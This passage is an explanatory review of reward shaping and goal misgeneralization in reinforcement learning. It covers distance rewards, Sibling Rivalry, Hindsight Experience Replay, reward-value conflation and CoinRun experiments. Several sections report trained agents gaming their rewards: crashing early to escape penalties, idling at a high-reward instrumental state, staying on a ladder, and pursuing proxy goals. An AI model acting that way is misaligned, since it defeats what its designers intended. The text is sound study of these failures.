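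In 200 test trials, agents trained with the graph reward always reached the goal. Agents trained with a plain distance-based reward, or with bonuses for seeing new things, never did. Agents rewarded for following a single planned path also always succeeded at first, but when Luo and Cai blocked three doors at random, their success rate fell to zero. The graph agents still succeeded in nearly every trial because the graph contained other routes. But the graph reward differs from the plain distance reward in more than its distance measure, so these results don't show how much of its advantage over that reward comes from using path length.

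### Four ways to measure distance

A shortest path is easy to compute in a simulator that has a map. Without a map, the designer has to use a cruder measure or train a neural network to learn the distance from experience. Yu and colleagues divide distance rewards by whether they use spatial distance, the number of steps to the goal, or similarity of meaning, such as how well a video of the agent matches a written description of the goal.

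| Measure | What it needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance | The positions of the agent and the goal | It ignores obstacles and the order in which things must happen |
| Shortest path | A map, and a new search for each goal | The map may be incomplete or out of date |
| Learned number of steps | Experience that connects many pairs of states | It may reflect roundabout behaviour, or be wrong for pairs the experience doesn't connect |
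| Similarity in a learned feature space | A network trained on images, video or text | States that look alike may be many steps apart |

A network can learn the number of steps to the goal from the rule that the distance is 0 at the goal and, from any other state, 1 plus the distance from the next state. Jiang and Qin (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Goal-Distance Gradient*, trained agents to reduce this estimate instead of earning rewards. The agents still had trouble with obstacles. In a maze of four rooms, an agent would usually head straight for the goal and run into a wall, and wider walls were harder to get around.

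Their remedy was to look for a "bridge point", a state b for which

distance(start, b) + distance(b, goal) < distance(start, goal)

The agent then goes to b first and then to the goal. No such state could exist if the shortest-path distances were correct, because going through b is itself a route from the start to the goal. Every bridge point is therefore evidence of an error in the learned distances.

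Some newer methods rule out this kind of error by design. *Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Quasimetric Representations* (2025) explains that a *quasimetric* is a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, meaning that the direct distance between two points is never more than the distance through a third. Unlike ordinary distance, a quasimetric can differ by direction. For example, a robot might need one step to get off a ledge but twenty to climb back.

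Some learned distances can't represent the ledge. *Graph-Assisted Stitching for Offline Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a network that maps each state to a point in a feature space, so that the straight-line distance between two points matches the fewest steps between their states. This distance can represent a wall, because the network can place the wall's two sides far apart. But straight-line distance is the same in both directions, so the network would have to give the drop and the climb the same length.

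Yamada, Pence and Singh (2026), in *Learning Goal-Reaching Quasimetric Geometry From Finite-Time Reachability*, account for direction and estimate from data what the agent can reach within a limited time. Their method matched or beat earlier quasimetric methods on a standard set of goal-reaching tasks. However, they use the learned distance as the agent's value function instead of adding it to the reward.

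The training data can also make the distance measure misleading. *Learning from Demonstrations via Capability-Aware Goal Sampling* (2026) describes a method that trains a network to predict how many steps separate two states from the same imagined sequence of actions. The agent's reward is the negative of that prediction. If the agent wandered for 30 steps between two neighbouring cells, that example teaches the network a distance of 30. *Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes the same limitation in a popular family of methods, which learn the distance under the behaviour in the data rather than the shortest distance.

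Pairs of states that the data never connects cause a different problem. *ChronoSRL* (2026) trains a network to match measured travel times, but there is no measured time between a state and a goal that no recorded attempt links. The network could place them close together, which would recreate the dead end behind the wall. *ChronoSRL* therefore assumes that such goals are at least a certain number of steps away, and penalizes the network for predicting fewer. The penalty helps only to the extent that this assumption is right.

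*TimeRewarder* (2025) comes closest to a learned hot-cold reward. It trains a network on videos to estimate how much progress separates two frames. During training, the agent receives the estimate for each pair of consecutive frames, a number between −1 and 1, plus a sparse reward for success. No one has to define a distance or draw a map. However, the network estimates each step's progress separately, so the rewards around a loop need not add up to zero, and an agent might be able to exploit estimation errors by circling.

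### Learning from pairs of attempts

Instead of looking for a better distance, Trott, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *Keeping Your Distance*, changed how the agent learns from a misleading one. In most of their experiments, the agent gets its whole reward at the end of the episode: 1 if it reached the goal, and otherwise minus its final distance from it. Their method, Sibling Rivalry, compares pairs of attempts to detect where the agent is getting stuck. One round of training works as follows:

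1. The agent makes two attempts with the same policy, starting point and goal.
2. Each attempt treats the place where the other one ended as an "anti-goal", a place to avoid. If it reached the goal, it scores 1. Otherwise it scores its distance from the anti-goal minus its distance from the goal, or 0 if that number is positive.
3. The algorithm always learns from the attempt that ended further from the goal.
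4. It learns from the closer attempt only if that attempt reached the goal, or if the two attempts ended within a set distance ε of each other.
5. After collecting a batch of such pairs, an ordinary algorithm such as PPO updates the policy.

Suppose the agent keeps ending up in a dead end 2 metres from the goal. The last column shows what an attempt scores when the other attempt in its pair ended there:

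| Where the attempt ends | Distance to goal | Distance to dead end | Plain distance reward | Sibling Rivalry score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the dead end | 2 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Straight back from the wall | 6 | 4 | −6 | −2 |
| Around the end of the wall | 3 | 4 | −3 | 0 |
| At the goal | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The plain distance reward makes the dead end the best place to finish apart from the goal, but no place scores lower than the dead end under Sibling Rivalry. This is because, by the triangle inequality, the agent's distance from the goal can exceed its distance from the dead end by at most 2.

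If one attempt ends in the dead end and the other ends 4 metres back from the wall, the first scores 0 and the second −2. Learning from the first would teach the agent to go to the dead end, so in the fourth step the algorithm discards that attempt unless ε is 4 or more.

The extra reward disappears as the agent improves. When one attempt reaches the goal and the other fails, the failed attempt's anti-goal is the goal itself. Its distances to the goal and the anti-goal then cancel, so it scores 0, as it would under the sparse reward.

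Trott and colleagues tested Sibling Rivalry in a maze where the agent knew its own coordinates and the goal's but couldn't see the walls. With the plain distance reward, the agent learned to go to a corridor along the top of the maze and didn't reach the goal in any of five runs. With Sibling Rivalry, it solved the maze in all five. Hindsight Experience Replay, which learns from a failed attempt by treating the place the agent reached as the goal, succeeded in only one run. The plain distance reward also failed with a simulated four-legged robot in a U-shaped maze, while Sibling Rivalry worked.

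Another of their tasks has a dead end without any obstacle. The agent moves around a 13 × 13 grid and switches pixels on or off to copy a picture, and its distance from the goal is the number of wrong pixels. Every correct switch brings it closer, so it never has to move away from the goal. But the grid starts blank, and if the picture has 17 of the 169 pixels on, nine out of ten random switches increase the distance. The agent with the plain distance reward learned to stop switching pixels before it could learn which ones to switch. The same thing happened in the video game Minecraft, where agents that had to build structures stopped placing blocks within about 1,000 episodes.

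Sibling Rivalry overcame both problems, although Hindsight Experience Replay also learned the pixel task quickly. In both cases, then, the distance measure was accurate, but the agent generalized wrongly from early failures.

The method's main weakness is the setting ε. If ε is too small, the algorithm throws away too many of the closer attempts and the agent explores without making progress, and if it is too large, the agent gets stuck as before. In the longest U-shaped maze, where almost every other point looked worse than the dead end, success depended strongly on choosing ε well. The method works without a map, but the designer may need several training runs to find a good ε.

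### Deliberately wrong guidance

Edmondson and Petrick tested how much wrong guidance different algorithms can tolerate in *Navigating Errors* (2025). They used a grid world in which the agent crosses a frozen lake with holes, and a maze in which it pushes a ball. The shaping rewards guided the agent along two edges of the map instead of the more direct diagonal, so they could tell from its route whether it was following the guidance. They then reversed the sign of the shaping reward on randomly chosen steps, at error rates from 0 to 50%, which made good moves look bad and vice versa. They trained each algorithm 15 times at each error rate.

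| Algorithm | Task | Effect of reversed rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning with a table of estimates | Lake | At 10%, early learning took about twice as long; near 40%, agents usually failed to find a good policy |
| DQN | Lake | Unstable above 10%, but only one of 60 runs at rates up to 30% ended without a good policy |
| SAC | Maze | Slower and less stable at 30%; no reliable learning at 40% |
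| PPO | Maze | Little effect up to 30%; unstable at 40%; complete failure at 50% |

In their own summary, Edmondson and Petrick judge DQN and SAC more harshly, putting the point where training becomes untenable below 30% for both. They suggest that these two algorithms do worse because they store past experience and learn from it repeatedly, so a single reversed reward can distort their training many times. Q-learning and PPO soon discard their experience. Recomputing the shaping reward each time an algorithm reuses an old experience might fix this, but Edmondson and Petrick didn't test it.

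These results are encouraging for guidance that is wrong at random. If 30% of the rewards have the wrong sign, the average shaping reward still has the right sign, at 40% of its original size. At 40% errors it shrinks to 20%, and at 50% it vanishes, which fits the collapse of PPO at that rate. An agent that tries each move often enough can average out random errors, but not a dead end, where the misleading reward is the same every time. The agent behind the wall earns −1.4 each time it takes the first step of the detour.

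## Experiments that compare both rewards on the same task

A distance reward can do worse than a sparse reward if it leads the agent into a dead end, but it can save most of the training time if it always guides the agent the right way. Many real tasks fall between these cases, so researchers have to train agents with both rewards and compare the results. Few have tested the hot-cold reward itself, and most use a distance-level or potential-based reward that they call "dense".

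### Aligning crystals

Before many kinds of experiment on a crystal, physicists have to turn it until one of its symmetry axes lines up with the beam. They usually do this by hand, using the pattern of spots made by X-rays scattering off the crystal. In *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning*, Oppliger, Stifter and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to do this from simulated images of these patterns. At each step the agent turns the crystal by up to 10 degrees around each of two axes. It succeeds if it gets within five degrees of a target orientation in at most 50 steps.

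Their main reward for step t is a hot-cold reward, with 100 added on success:

100 × (old angle to target − new angle to target) / (starting angle × √t)

Dividing by the starting angle makes the total reward for the whole trip about the same from any start. Dividing by √t encourages the agent to hurry, because the same turn earns half as much at step 4 as at step 1. It also means a turn toward the target followed by a turn back earns a small net reward, since the turn back comes later and is penalized less. But this does little harm, because an agent that keeps swinging back and forth can never collect more than it earned for the first turn.

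Oppliger and colleagues trained agents on a cubic crystal with DrM, an algorithm designed for learning from images. They compared the hot-cold reward with a sparse reward that gave −1 per step and 100 on success, and averaged the results over five runs. Agents with the hot-cold reward learned faster, but those with the sparse reward performed just as well by the end of training.

A cubic crystal is a fairly easy case for a sparse reward because it has six equivalent target directions. A random direction has about a 1% chance of being within five degrees of one of them, so an agent that makes 50 random turns has a fair chance of succeeding by luck.

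The result was different when the target was much harder to hit. *Learning Reach-Avoid Task with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a simulated robot arm that has to reach a 1 cm target in a large workspace. A random policy has a 0.006% chance of reaching the target and needs 2 million steps on average to get its first reward. The agent with the sparse reward never learned the task. An agent with a dense reward and another with an intermediate, "semi-sparse" reward both learned it, and the one with the dense reward learned faster and ended with a more precise policy.

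In the same experiments, a small penalty for acceleration made the arm's movements up to 12% gentler but slowed early learning. With a larger penalty, the agent learned to quit early by crashing at once, since a crash ended the episode and stopped the penalties.

### Starting sparse and switching to dense

A designer can also use the two rewards at different times. In *From Sparse to Dense*, Park, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained agents with a sparse reward first and added a distance reward later. They compare this to toddlers, who explore freely before they pursue particular goals. They also cite an experiment by the psychologist Edward Tolman, in which rats that had explored a maze without food did better than other rats once he put food in it.

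Their dense reward is potential-based. The potential is the largest possible distance in the environment minus the agent's distance to the goal, so it is never negative. They compared four schedules: sparse throughout, dense throughout, sparse then dense, and dense then sparse. For the two mixed schedules, they tried switching after about 8%, 17% and 25% of training. Each result is an average of at least six runs, and a higher score is better:

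| Task | Sparse | Dense | Dense, then sparse (best) | Sparse, then dense (best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing a spacecraft | 142.5 | 139.7 | 142.4 | 168.9 |
| Moving a cart with a balanced pole to a goal | 0.1 | 3.9 | 1.6 | 14.6 |
| Reaching with a UR5 robot arm | 0 | 64.2 | 0 | 94.2 |
| Cross-shaped maze, three goals | 57–65 | 58–69 | 57–64 | 64–82 |
| Cluttered playroom | 17.5 | 18.9 | 17.6 | 25.8 |

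They used SAC for the first three tasks. SAC is an algorithm that also rewards the agent for keeping its actions varied.

Switching from sparse to dense gave the best score on every task, but the comparison somewhat favors it, because the last column of the table shows the best of three switching times while the sparse and dense columns each show a single setting. The switching time mattered a lot. On the robot arm, the two earlier switches scored about 66, barely above the dense reward alone, while the latest scored 94. On the landing task, switching after 17% of training gave an average score of 63, well below either reward alone, with a spread of 161.

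The robot arm result is also puzzling. An agent trained with only the sparse reward scored zero, so the sparse phase probably gave the arm few rewards, if any. Park and colleagues say the sparse phase helps because the agent explores more widely and starts the dense phase with better network parameters. SAC's bonus for varied actions could have this effect even when every reward is zero. If so, the sparse reward itself contributes nothing, and a period of random movement might work just as well.

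Park and colleagues also studied the *loss landscape*. A learning algorithm adjusts a network's parameters to reduce a number called the loss, which we can picture as the height of a landscape where each point is a different set of parameters. To draw this landscape, the researchers changed the trained parameters along two directions and plotted the average loss at each point. An earlier version of the study, *Unveiling the Significance of Toddler-Inspired Reward Transition in Goal-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2024), reported that switching from sparse to dense rewards made the landscape smoother, with shallower local minima. This could make it easier for the algorithm to escape a bad policy.

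The 2025 study also measures *sharpness*, or how much the loss can rise when the parameters change by a small fixed amount. Many researchers think networks in wide, flat valleys of the loss perform better in new situations. On the landing task, the best agents had a sharpness of 7.5, compared with 8.7 for the dense reward and 9.0 for the sparse one. But agents that switched at the other two times had average values of 27 and 1,232.

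On the robot arm, the agents that scored zero had the lowest sharpness. Park and colleagues suggest that the sparse-reward agents' networks had barely changed during training, which would make the measure misleading. This explanation is reasonable, but it also means we can't use low sharpness to judge whether an agent has learned well. The smoother landscape may be a side effect of successful training rather than its cause.

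### A step penalty against a distance reward

Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, found that the slower reward can produce the better policy. They trained a simulated two-jointed arm to move its fingertip to a target, in an easy version with a large target and a hard version with a small one. They compared three set-ups:

| Set-up | Reward per step | End of episode |
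|---|---|---|
| Distance-level | Minus the distance to the target; +1 inside it | After 1,000 steps |
| Contact | 0; +1 inside the target | After 1,000 steps |
| Step penalty | −1 | When the fingertip reaches the target and almost stops |

In the step-penalty set-up, the agent can't escape the penalties by letting time run out. At the time limit, the arm moves to a new starting position, but the target stays where it is and the penalties keep adding up. The agent is also penalized for the time the reset takes.

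Vasan and colleagues trained 30 agents per set-up, all with SAC and the same settings. The distance-level agents learned fastest, while the step-penalty agents learned slowest and varied most between runs. After training, however, the step-penalty agents reached the target about three times as fast in the easy version and twice as fast in the hard one, and then stayed on it for longer.

In the hard version, the step-penalty agents earned more of the distance-level reward than the agents trained on it, so the distance-level agents hadn't found the best policy for their own reward. Their poor results were therefore at least partly a failure of learning and can't be explained only by the reward favouring the wrong behaviour.

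The comparison doesn't isolate the distance term, though. Only the step-penalty agents had to stop at the target to end the episode, and an agent that has learned to stop will stay there longer. The other agents did badly when Vasan and colleagues tested them on the step-penalty task, mainly because they struggled to slow down enough. Episode lengths also differed.

Vasan and colleagues also tried to predict whether a step penalty would work. They let an untrained agent act at random for 20,000 steps and counted how often it reached the goal. Agents learned better on tasks where this count was higher, and a count of about 10 seemed to be enough. SAC keeps the 100,000 most recent steps in memory and learns from them. At that rate, they include about 50 successes. SAC draws batches of 256 steps, so about one batch in eight contains a success.

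The number of lucky hits also depends on the time limit. A very short limit may not give the agent time to reach the goal, while with a very long one, it can spend most of its time stuck somewhere useless. On a real Franka robot arm, random movement produced about 13 hits with a limit of 3 or 6 seconds but only 8 with a limit of 30 seconds.

Using this rule as a guide, Vasan and colleagues trained two real robot arms and two small wheeled robots from camera images, with only the step penalty as a reward. Each robot had to get close enough to an object for it to fill a set share of the image, such as 12% for a bean bag on a table. All four learned within 60,000 to 160,000 steps, in five runs each. On the two arms, the researchers also trained agents with a reward for keeping the target large and central in the image. The step-penalty agents were again faster, though only marginally, and stayed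 on target longer.

### Direct and potential-based shaping on a humanoid

*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Jeon, Heim and colleagues, 2023) compares two forms of shaping on a simulated humanoid robot that had to run at a commanded speed and direction. The task reward is already dense, because at every step the robot earns more the closer it is to the commanded speed. The study therefore doesn't test whether a sparse reward needs shaping.

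The shaping rewards encouraged the robot to keep its body upright, its height at 0.60 metres, and its legs symmetrical and pointing forward. In the direct version, the robot earns a reward at every step for how well it meets each of these three standards, like a distance-level reward. In the potential-based version, it earns a reward only for improving. The experiment used PPO to train ten agents with each version and ten without shaping.

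The unshaped, direct-shaping and potential-based agents ended up with similar task rewards. The potential-based agents learned slightly faster and ended with slightly more task reward, and their results varied about half as much between runs. The unshaped agents often ran with their legs turned inward and fell when turning at high speed. Both kinds of shaping fixed both problems. But the direct-shaping agents earned slightly less task reward than the unshaped ones, apparently because they focused too much on the shaping rewards. Their average height was 0.596 metres, almost exactly the value the designers had picked by hand, while the potential-based agents settled at 0.639 metres.

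Potential-based and direct rewards differed most when Jeon and colleagues varied the size of each shaping reward from a tenth to ten times its normal value. Performance changed little with the potential-based rewards, but large direct rewards led agents to meet the shaping standards and run less well. A large reward for staying upright hurt performance most, because a running body naturally leans and sways.

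Strictly speaking, Jeon and colleagues' potential-based rewards don't keep the guarantee. They found that training was unstable with the usual discount factor in the shaping formula, so they set γ to 1 there but left it at 0.99 for the agent. This gives the plain hot-cold form, which is potential-based shaping plus a small extra term, as in the wall example. Here the extra term is a direct reward at 1% strength. Even at ten times the normal size, it adds only a tenth of a direct reward with a weight of 1, which helps explain why the designers had so much room for error. The rewards for improvement are also small, because the robot chooses an action 100 times a second and its posture changes little between steps.

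### Hindsight relabelling

The sparse reward's main weakness is that failed attempts teach the agent nothing. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, found a way to learn from them without a distance reward. A hockey player who misses the net to the right has still learned how to hit a net that stands further to the right. Hindsight Experience Replay, or HER, applies this idea as follows:

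1. The agent receives a goal and makes an attempt. Its policy takes both the current state and the goal as inputs.
2. The algorithm stores every step of the attempt together with the goal and the reward. If the agent failed, every reward is −1.
3. The algorithm picks one or more places that the agent actually reached, such as where it finished.
4. It stores the same steps again as if one of those places had been the goal, and recalculates the rewards. The step that reached the new goal now counts as a success.
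5. The agent learns from a random mixture of original and relabelled steps.

In the corridor, an agent with cell 10 as its goal might wander and finish in cell 4. Relabelling turns this into a successful attempt to reach cell 4. Once the agent can reach cell 4 reliably, its random moves will take it further, so the relabelled goals get harder as it improves. Because the network takes the goal as an input, it can also apply what it learns about one cell to others, including cell 10.

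HER needs a task with many possible goals and a way to check whether a state meets a given goal. It also needs an algorithm that can learn from experience gathered under a different policy, because the agent was pursuing another goal when it made the relabelled moves. Q-learning and DQN can do this, but standard PPO can't.

Andrychowicz and colleagues first tried HER on a puzzle in which the agent flips one bit at a time to match a target pattern. DQN alone could solve the puzzle with up to 13 bits, while DQN with HER could solve it with 50 bits, which allow about 10¹⁵ patterns.

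"Hindsight Experience Replay" (HER) trained a simulated robot arm on three tasks: pushing a box across a table, hitting a puck so that it slid to a target beyond the arm's reach, and lifting a box to a point in the air. It used DDPG, an algorithm similar to Q-learning for continuous movements, and averaged the results of five runs. With the sparse reward, DDPG alone solved none of the tasks, but DDPG with HER solved all three almost perfectly. The best version of HER relabelled each step's goal with four or eight places that the object reached later in the same attempt.

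The lifting policy also ran on a real arm, where it succeeded in two of five trials. After retraining with small random errors in the box's position, it succeeded in all five.

### The arm that stopped touching the box

Andrychowicz and colleagues expected a distance reward to help on these tasks too. They replaced the sparse reward with

λ × (old distance)ᵖ − (new distance)ᵖ

where the distance is between the object and its target. With λ = 1 and p = 1 this is the hot-cold reward, and with λ = 0 and p = 1 it is the distance-level reward. None of the versions they tried solved any of the three tasks, with or without HER. The best was minus the squared distance. Rescaling the rewards, capping long distances and adding a reward for moving the gripper toward the object didn't help either.

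They suggest two reasons. The distance reward doesn't measure whether the object ends close enough to the target, which is required to solve the task. It also punishes clumsy early attempts, because an arm that can't yet control the box will often push it the wrong way. Some agents learned not to touch the box at all. Trott and colleagues later saw the same avoidance in the agents that stopped switching pixels.

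The distance also provides no guidance on how to start, because it stays the same until the gripper touches the object. Until then, the hot-cold reward is zero whatever the arm does.

*Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (2018) later reported a less extreme result from experiments with DDPG on simulated arms and hands, which tested both rewards with and without HER. This time, agents with HER did learn from dense rewards, though they still did better with sparse ones. Without HER, dense rewards were usually easier to learn from.

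According to the 2018 paper, part of the explanation is that the network that estimates returns only has to distinguish success from failure with a sparse reward, while a distance reward makes it predict exact distances over the rest of the episode. The distance reward also pushes the agent to move straight to the goal, even when another strategy would work better.

*RoboBallet* (2025), which trained several robot arms to share a set of reaching tasks, reports that hindsight experience replay (HER) did about as well as a well-tuned shaped reward. The researchers chose HER because it was simpler. *Dynamic Object Masks as Goal Representations for Visual Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that HER can still need a lot of experience in complex environments. HER also failed in four of five runs in Trott and colleagues' maze.

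### When each reward does better

| Study | Task | Faster learning | Better final policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oppliger and colleagues | Aligning a cubic crystal | Hot-cold | No difference |
| *Learning Reach-Avoid Task with Reinforcement Learning* | Reaching a 1 cm target | Dense | Dense; sparse failed |
| Park and colleagues | Landing, reaching and mazes | Sparse, then dense | Sparse, then dense, with the right switching time |
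| Vasan and colleagues | Reaching with a two-jointed arm | Distance-level | Step penalty |
| Jeon and colleagues | Running humanoid | Potential-based, slightly | Potential-based, slightly |
| Andrychowicz and colleagues, without HER | Moving objects with an arm | Neither | Neither |
| Andrychowicz and colleagues, with HER | Moving objects with an arm | Sparse | Sparse |

The chance of reaching the goal by accident explains much of the pattern. Vasan and colleagues' rule of thumb is that a sparse reward needs about one accidental success per 2,000 steps. The sparse reward failed in the 1 cm reaching task, where a random agent succeeds once in 2 million steps.

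The same thing happens outside robotics. *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes models that solve puzzles by generating videos and earn a reward only for a correct solution. On mazes, 1,000 training steps raised the model's success rate from 66.1% to 72.9%. On FlowFree, a harder puzzle, the rate went from 2.4% to 2.5%.

The number of moves that earn a reward is a poor measure of a random agent's chance of reaching the goal. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (2025) defines reward density as the share of possible moves that earn more than the usual reward, and argues that it doesn't show how hard a task is. In the 10-cell corridor with only left and right moves, one move in 20 earns a reward. If every step left instead sends the agent back to cell 0, that share stays the same, but a random agent takes about 19 times as long to reach the goal.

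A distance reward also has to match real progress. Turning a crystal toward its target always helps, and an arm in open space can usually move straight to a point. But to push a box, the arm first has to get behind it, which may mean moving the gripper away from the target. The reward for keeping the body upright failed when it was strong for a similar reason, since running well requires some leaning.

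Changing the algorithm can reverse which reward works better, as adding HER to DDPG did. Some algorithms also learn better from sparse rewards than others. *Intention-Conditioned Flow Occupancy Models* (2025) introduces InFOM, a method that did much better than the existing algorithm ReBRAC on sparse-reward reaching tasks with a simulated Jaco arm. When the researchers trained ReBRAC with minus the distance to the target as its reward, but still scored it on the original task, the gap became 3.6 times smaller, averaged over eight runs.

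Which reward looks better can also depend on what the researchers measure and when. Vasan and colleagues' distance-level reward would have looked best if they had compared only learning curves, but its agents took two to three times as long to reach the target. If Oppliger and colleagues had stopped training early, the hot-cold reward would have appeared to produce a better policy as well as faster learning.

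## Which goal the trained agent learns

An agent can learn a policy that is optimal in training and still do the wrong thing in a new situation. Suppose an agent has learned to walk from cell 0 to the goal in cell 10 of the corridor. The designer then moves the goal to cell 4 and starts the agent in cell 7. An agent that learned "go to the goal" turns left, while one that learned "go right" walks to cell 10. Whichever reward the designer used in training, sparse or hot-cold, the two agents earned equal returns.

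Here, an agent's goal is whatever it reliably steers toward when the situation changes. Hot-cold rewards are arguably more likely to teach the wrong goal, because they reward getting closer to the target, which the designer wants only as a means of reaching it. But agents trained with sparse rewards have learned wrong goals too.

### Rewarding means as if they were ends

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, distinguish *terminal goals*, which people want for their own sake, from *instrumental goals*, which they want because they lead to something else. If Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream, she may like vegetables, or she may dislike them but want to be healthy. In the second case, an assistant that assumes she likes vegetables will cook more of them when it should look for healthier ice cream.

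A shaped reward creates a similar ambiguity. The agent receives a single number at each step, which does not separate the reward for the end from the reward for the means. If the means earns enough reward, the best policy is to pursue it forever, as the agent that hovers in cell 9 does.

Marklund and colleagues ask how much of this mixing it takes to cause serious harm. They say that a reward *conflates* reward and value if, apart from rescaling or adding a constant, it equals

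(1 − β) × task reward + β × value

where the value of a state is what the best policy can expect to earn from there on. The degree of conflation, β, is above 0 and at most 1. At β = 1, the agent's reward for being in a state is the whole value of that state.

### A three-state example

Their example has three states and two actions, "move" and "stay":

- In the *common state*, the reward is 0. Moving succeeds with a small probability ε and takes the agent to the instrumental goal. Otherwise the agent remains where it is.
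- At the *instrumental goal*, the reward is −1 per step. The agent can stay as long as it likes or move on to the terminal goal.
- At the *terminal goal*, the reward is a large number M. The agent then returns to the common state.

A policy's score is its undiscounted average reward per step over an endless run. The best policy is to always move. With ε = 1/15 and M = 20, a round trip takes 17 steps on average, 15 of them in the common state, and earns 20 − 1 = 19, so the average reward is 19/17, or about 1.12 per step. The worst policy is to go to the instrumental goal and stay there, which averages −1 per step.

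The table shows what happens when the agent's reward is 85% task reward and 15% value. Values are relative to the common state.

| | Task reward | Value | Blended reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | 16.8 | 1.7 |
| Terminal goal | 20 | 18.9 | 19.8 |
| Average per step, always moving | 1.12 | | 1.26 |
| Average per step, staying at the instrumental goal | −1 | | 1.66 |

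The instrumental goal has a high value because it is one step from the terminal goal. When β is above about 0.13, the agent maximizes the blended reward by staying at the instrumental goal, which is the worst thing it can do for the task. Below that threshold, the best policy is still to keep moving.

For small ε and large M, the tipping point is roughly ε + 1/M. With ε = 0.001 and M = 10,000, a blend containing just over 0.1% value is enough to lower the average task reward from about 10 to −1. In the extended version of the paper, Marklund and colleagues (2025) prove that the agent ends up at −1 whenever ε is below β/3 and M is above 9/β². For 1% conflation (β = 0.01), this means ε below 1/300 and M above 90,000, although by the rougher formula an M of 200 would be enough.

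These degrees of conflation are small as percentages, but they can have a large effect on the reward. When M is 10,000, the instrumental goal has a value of nearly 10,000, so 0.11% of it adds about 11 to the reward of a state whose task reward is −1. A designer who checked each state's reward would see that this one had changed from negative to positive.

Marklund and colleagues attribute this sensitivity to two features of the environment. The agent can't return often to the states with high reward, and it can return often to some states with high value but low reward. The corridor where the agent hovered has similar features. But their theorem covers only the three-state example, and they expect their definition of conflation to be too strict for real tasks.

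They also describe a similar result from an earlier study by Ibarz and colleagues, in which agents played *Montezuma's Revenge* with a reward function learned from data instead of the game's own score. To finish the level, the agent has to use a ladder on its way to a key. The learned reward was high when the agent moved up the ladder, and the trained agent stayed on the top rung. The agent could revisit the ladder, but it could finish the level only once because that would have ended the game.

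### Where potential-based shaping avoids the problem

The blended reward gives the agent credit for being in a valuable state, so it resembles a distance-level reward. A hot-cold reward instead adds the change in value to the task reward. This change is 16.8 when the agent reaches the instrumental goal, 2.1 when it then reaches the terminal goal and −18.9 when it returns to the common state. The changes sum to zero over a round trip, and staying put also adds zero. The averages therefore remain 1.12 and −1 however much weight the designer gives the shaping. With no discounting, this hot-cold reward is exactly potential-based, so the result is an instance of the invariance theorem.

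The theorem that potential-based shaping preserves the best policy helps less when the task reward itself is wrong. Many designers now learn rewards from people's choices between short clips of behaviour. The standard method assumes that people pick the clip with more reward, but they may also consider what is likely to happen after each clip. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people do this and the clips are one step long, then with enough data the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant. Reward and value are then completely conflated, and adding potential-based shaping afterwards would preserve the faulty policy that is best under the learned reward.

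This result depends partly on the form of the learned reward. The choices analysed are between two steps from the same state, so a reward for the *change* in value would explain them equally well. The method instead produces a reward for being in valuable states because it assigns a number to each state rather than to each move.

A reward equal to an action's *advantage*, meaning how much worse the action is than the best one available, would also preserve the best policies. Marklund and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Knox and others that makes this point and also found that agents did poorly on several tasks when the learned reward only approximated the advantage. Errors in the approximation don't necessarily cancel along a route as differences in potential do.

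When two policies are equally good, such as "go right" and "go to the goal" in the corridor, the theorem also doesn't determine which one an agent learns. These two differ only when the goal moves, which happens after training.

### Sparse rewards and the wrong goal

Langosco, Koch and colleagues tested this with sparse rewards in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). *Goal misgeneralization* means that an agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the one its designers rewarded. The agent therefore scores poorly on that reward, unlike in reward hacking, where it scores well.

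The agents were trained with PPO on modified versions of Procgen, a set of simple video games that generates a new level for each episode. Most trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 different levels, so they couldn't succeed by memorising a route.

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent kept its skill at avoiding obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

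The coin may still have influenced the agent slightly, since the agent missed it less often than it would have if the coin had been invisible. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failures, and more randomization reduced them further.

Langosco and colleagues then made the wall at the end passable. PPO trains a policy network, which chooses actions, and a value network, which estimates returns. The value network gave its highest estimates just in front of the wall, whether or not a coin was there. But the policy network kept moving the agent right, through the wall, in all 114 episodes in which the agent reached it. The two networks had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin.

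In a maze game, the agent was a mouse rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese. When the cheese was always in the top right corner during training, the mouse went to that corner at test time and ignored cheese elsewhere. In another version, the mouse learned to go to a yellow diagonal line. When it then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it usually chose the gem, so it had learned the colour rather than the shape.

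Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined Langosco and colleagues' maze agents more closely. The agents were 15 networks, each trained with the cheese in a top right region of a different size, from 1 × 1 to 15 × 15 squares. They mainly studied the network trained with the 5 × 5 region. To measure its failures, they used mazes where the cheese was outside that region and the mouse had to choose at a fork between the cheese and the corner.

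| Training | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the top right 5 × 5 squares | Cheese elsewhere, with a forced choice | Missed the cheese in 28.6% of 5,239 mazes |
| Cheese in the top right 1 × 1 or 2 × 2 squares | Cheese elsewhere | Did not pursue cheese outside the top right 5 × 5 squares |
| Yellow line | Yellow gem or red line | Chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials |
| Coin next to the end wall | Passable wall | Went through the wall in all 114 cases |

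The 5 × 5 network reached the cheese more than half the time, and when it missed, it did not always go to the corner. This failure is milder than the usual description of a mouse that ignores the cheese. As in CoinRun, it was worse in networks with less varied training.

### Learning a means without being rewarded for it

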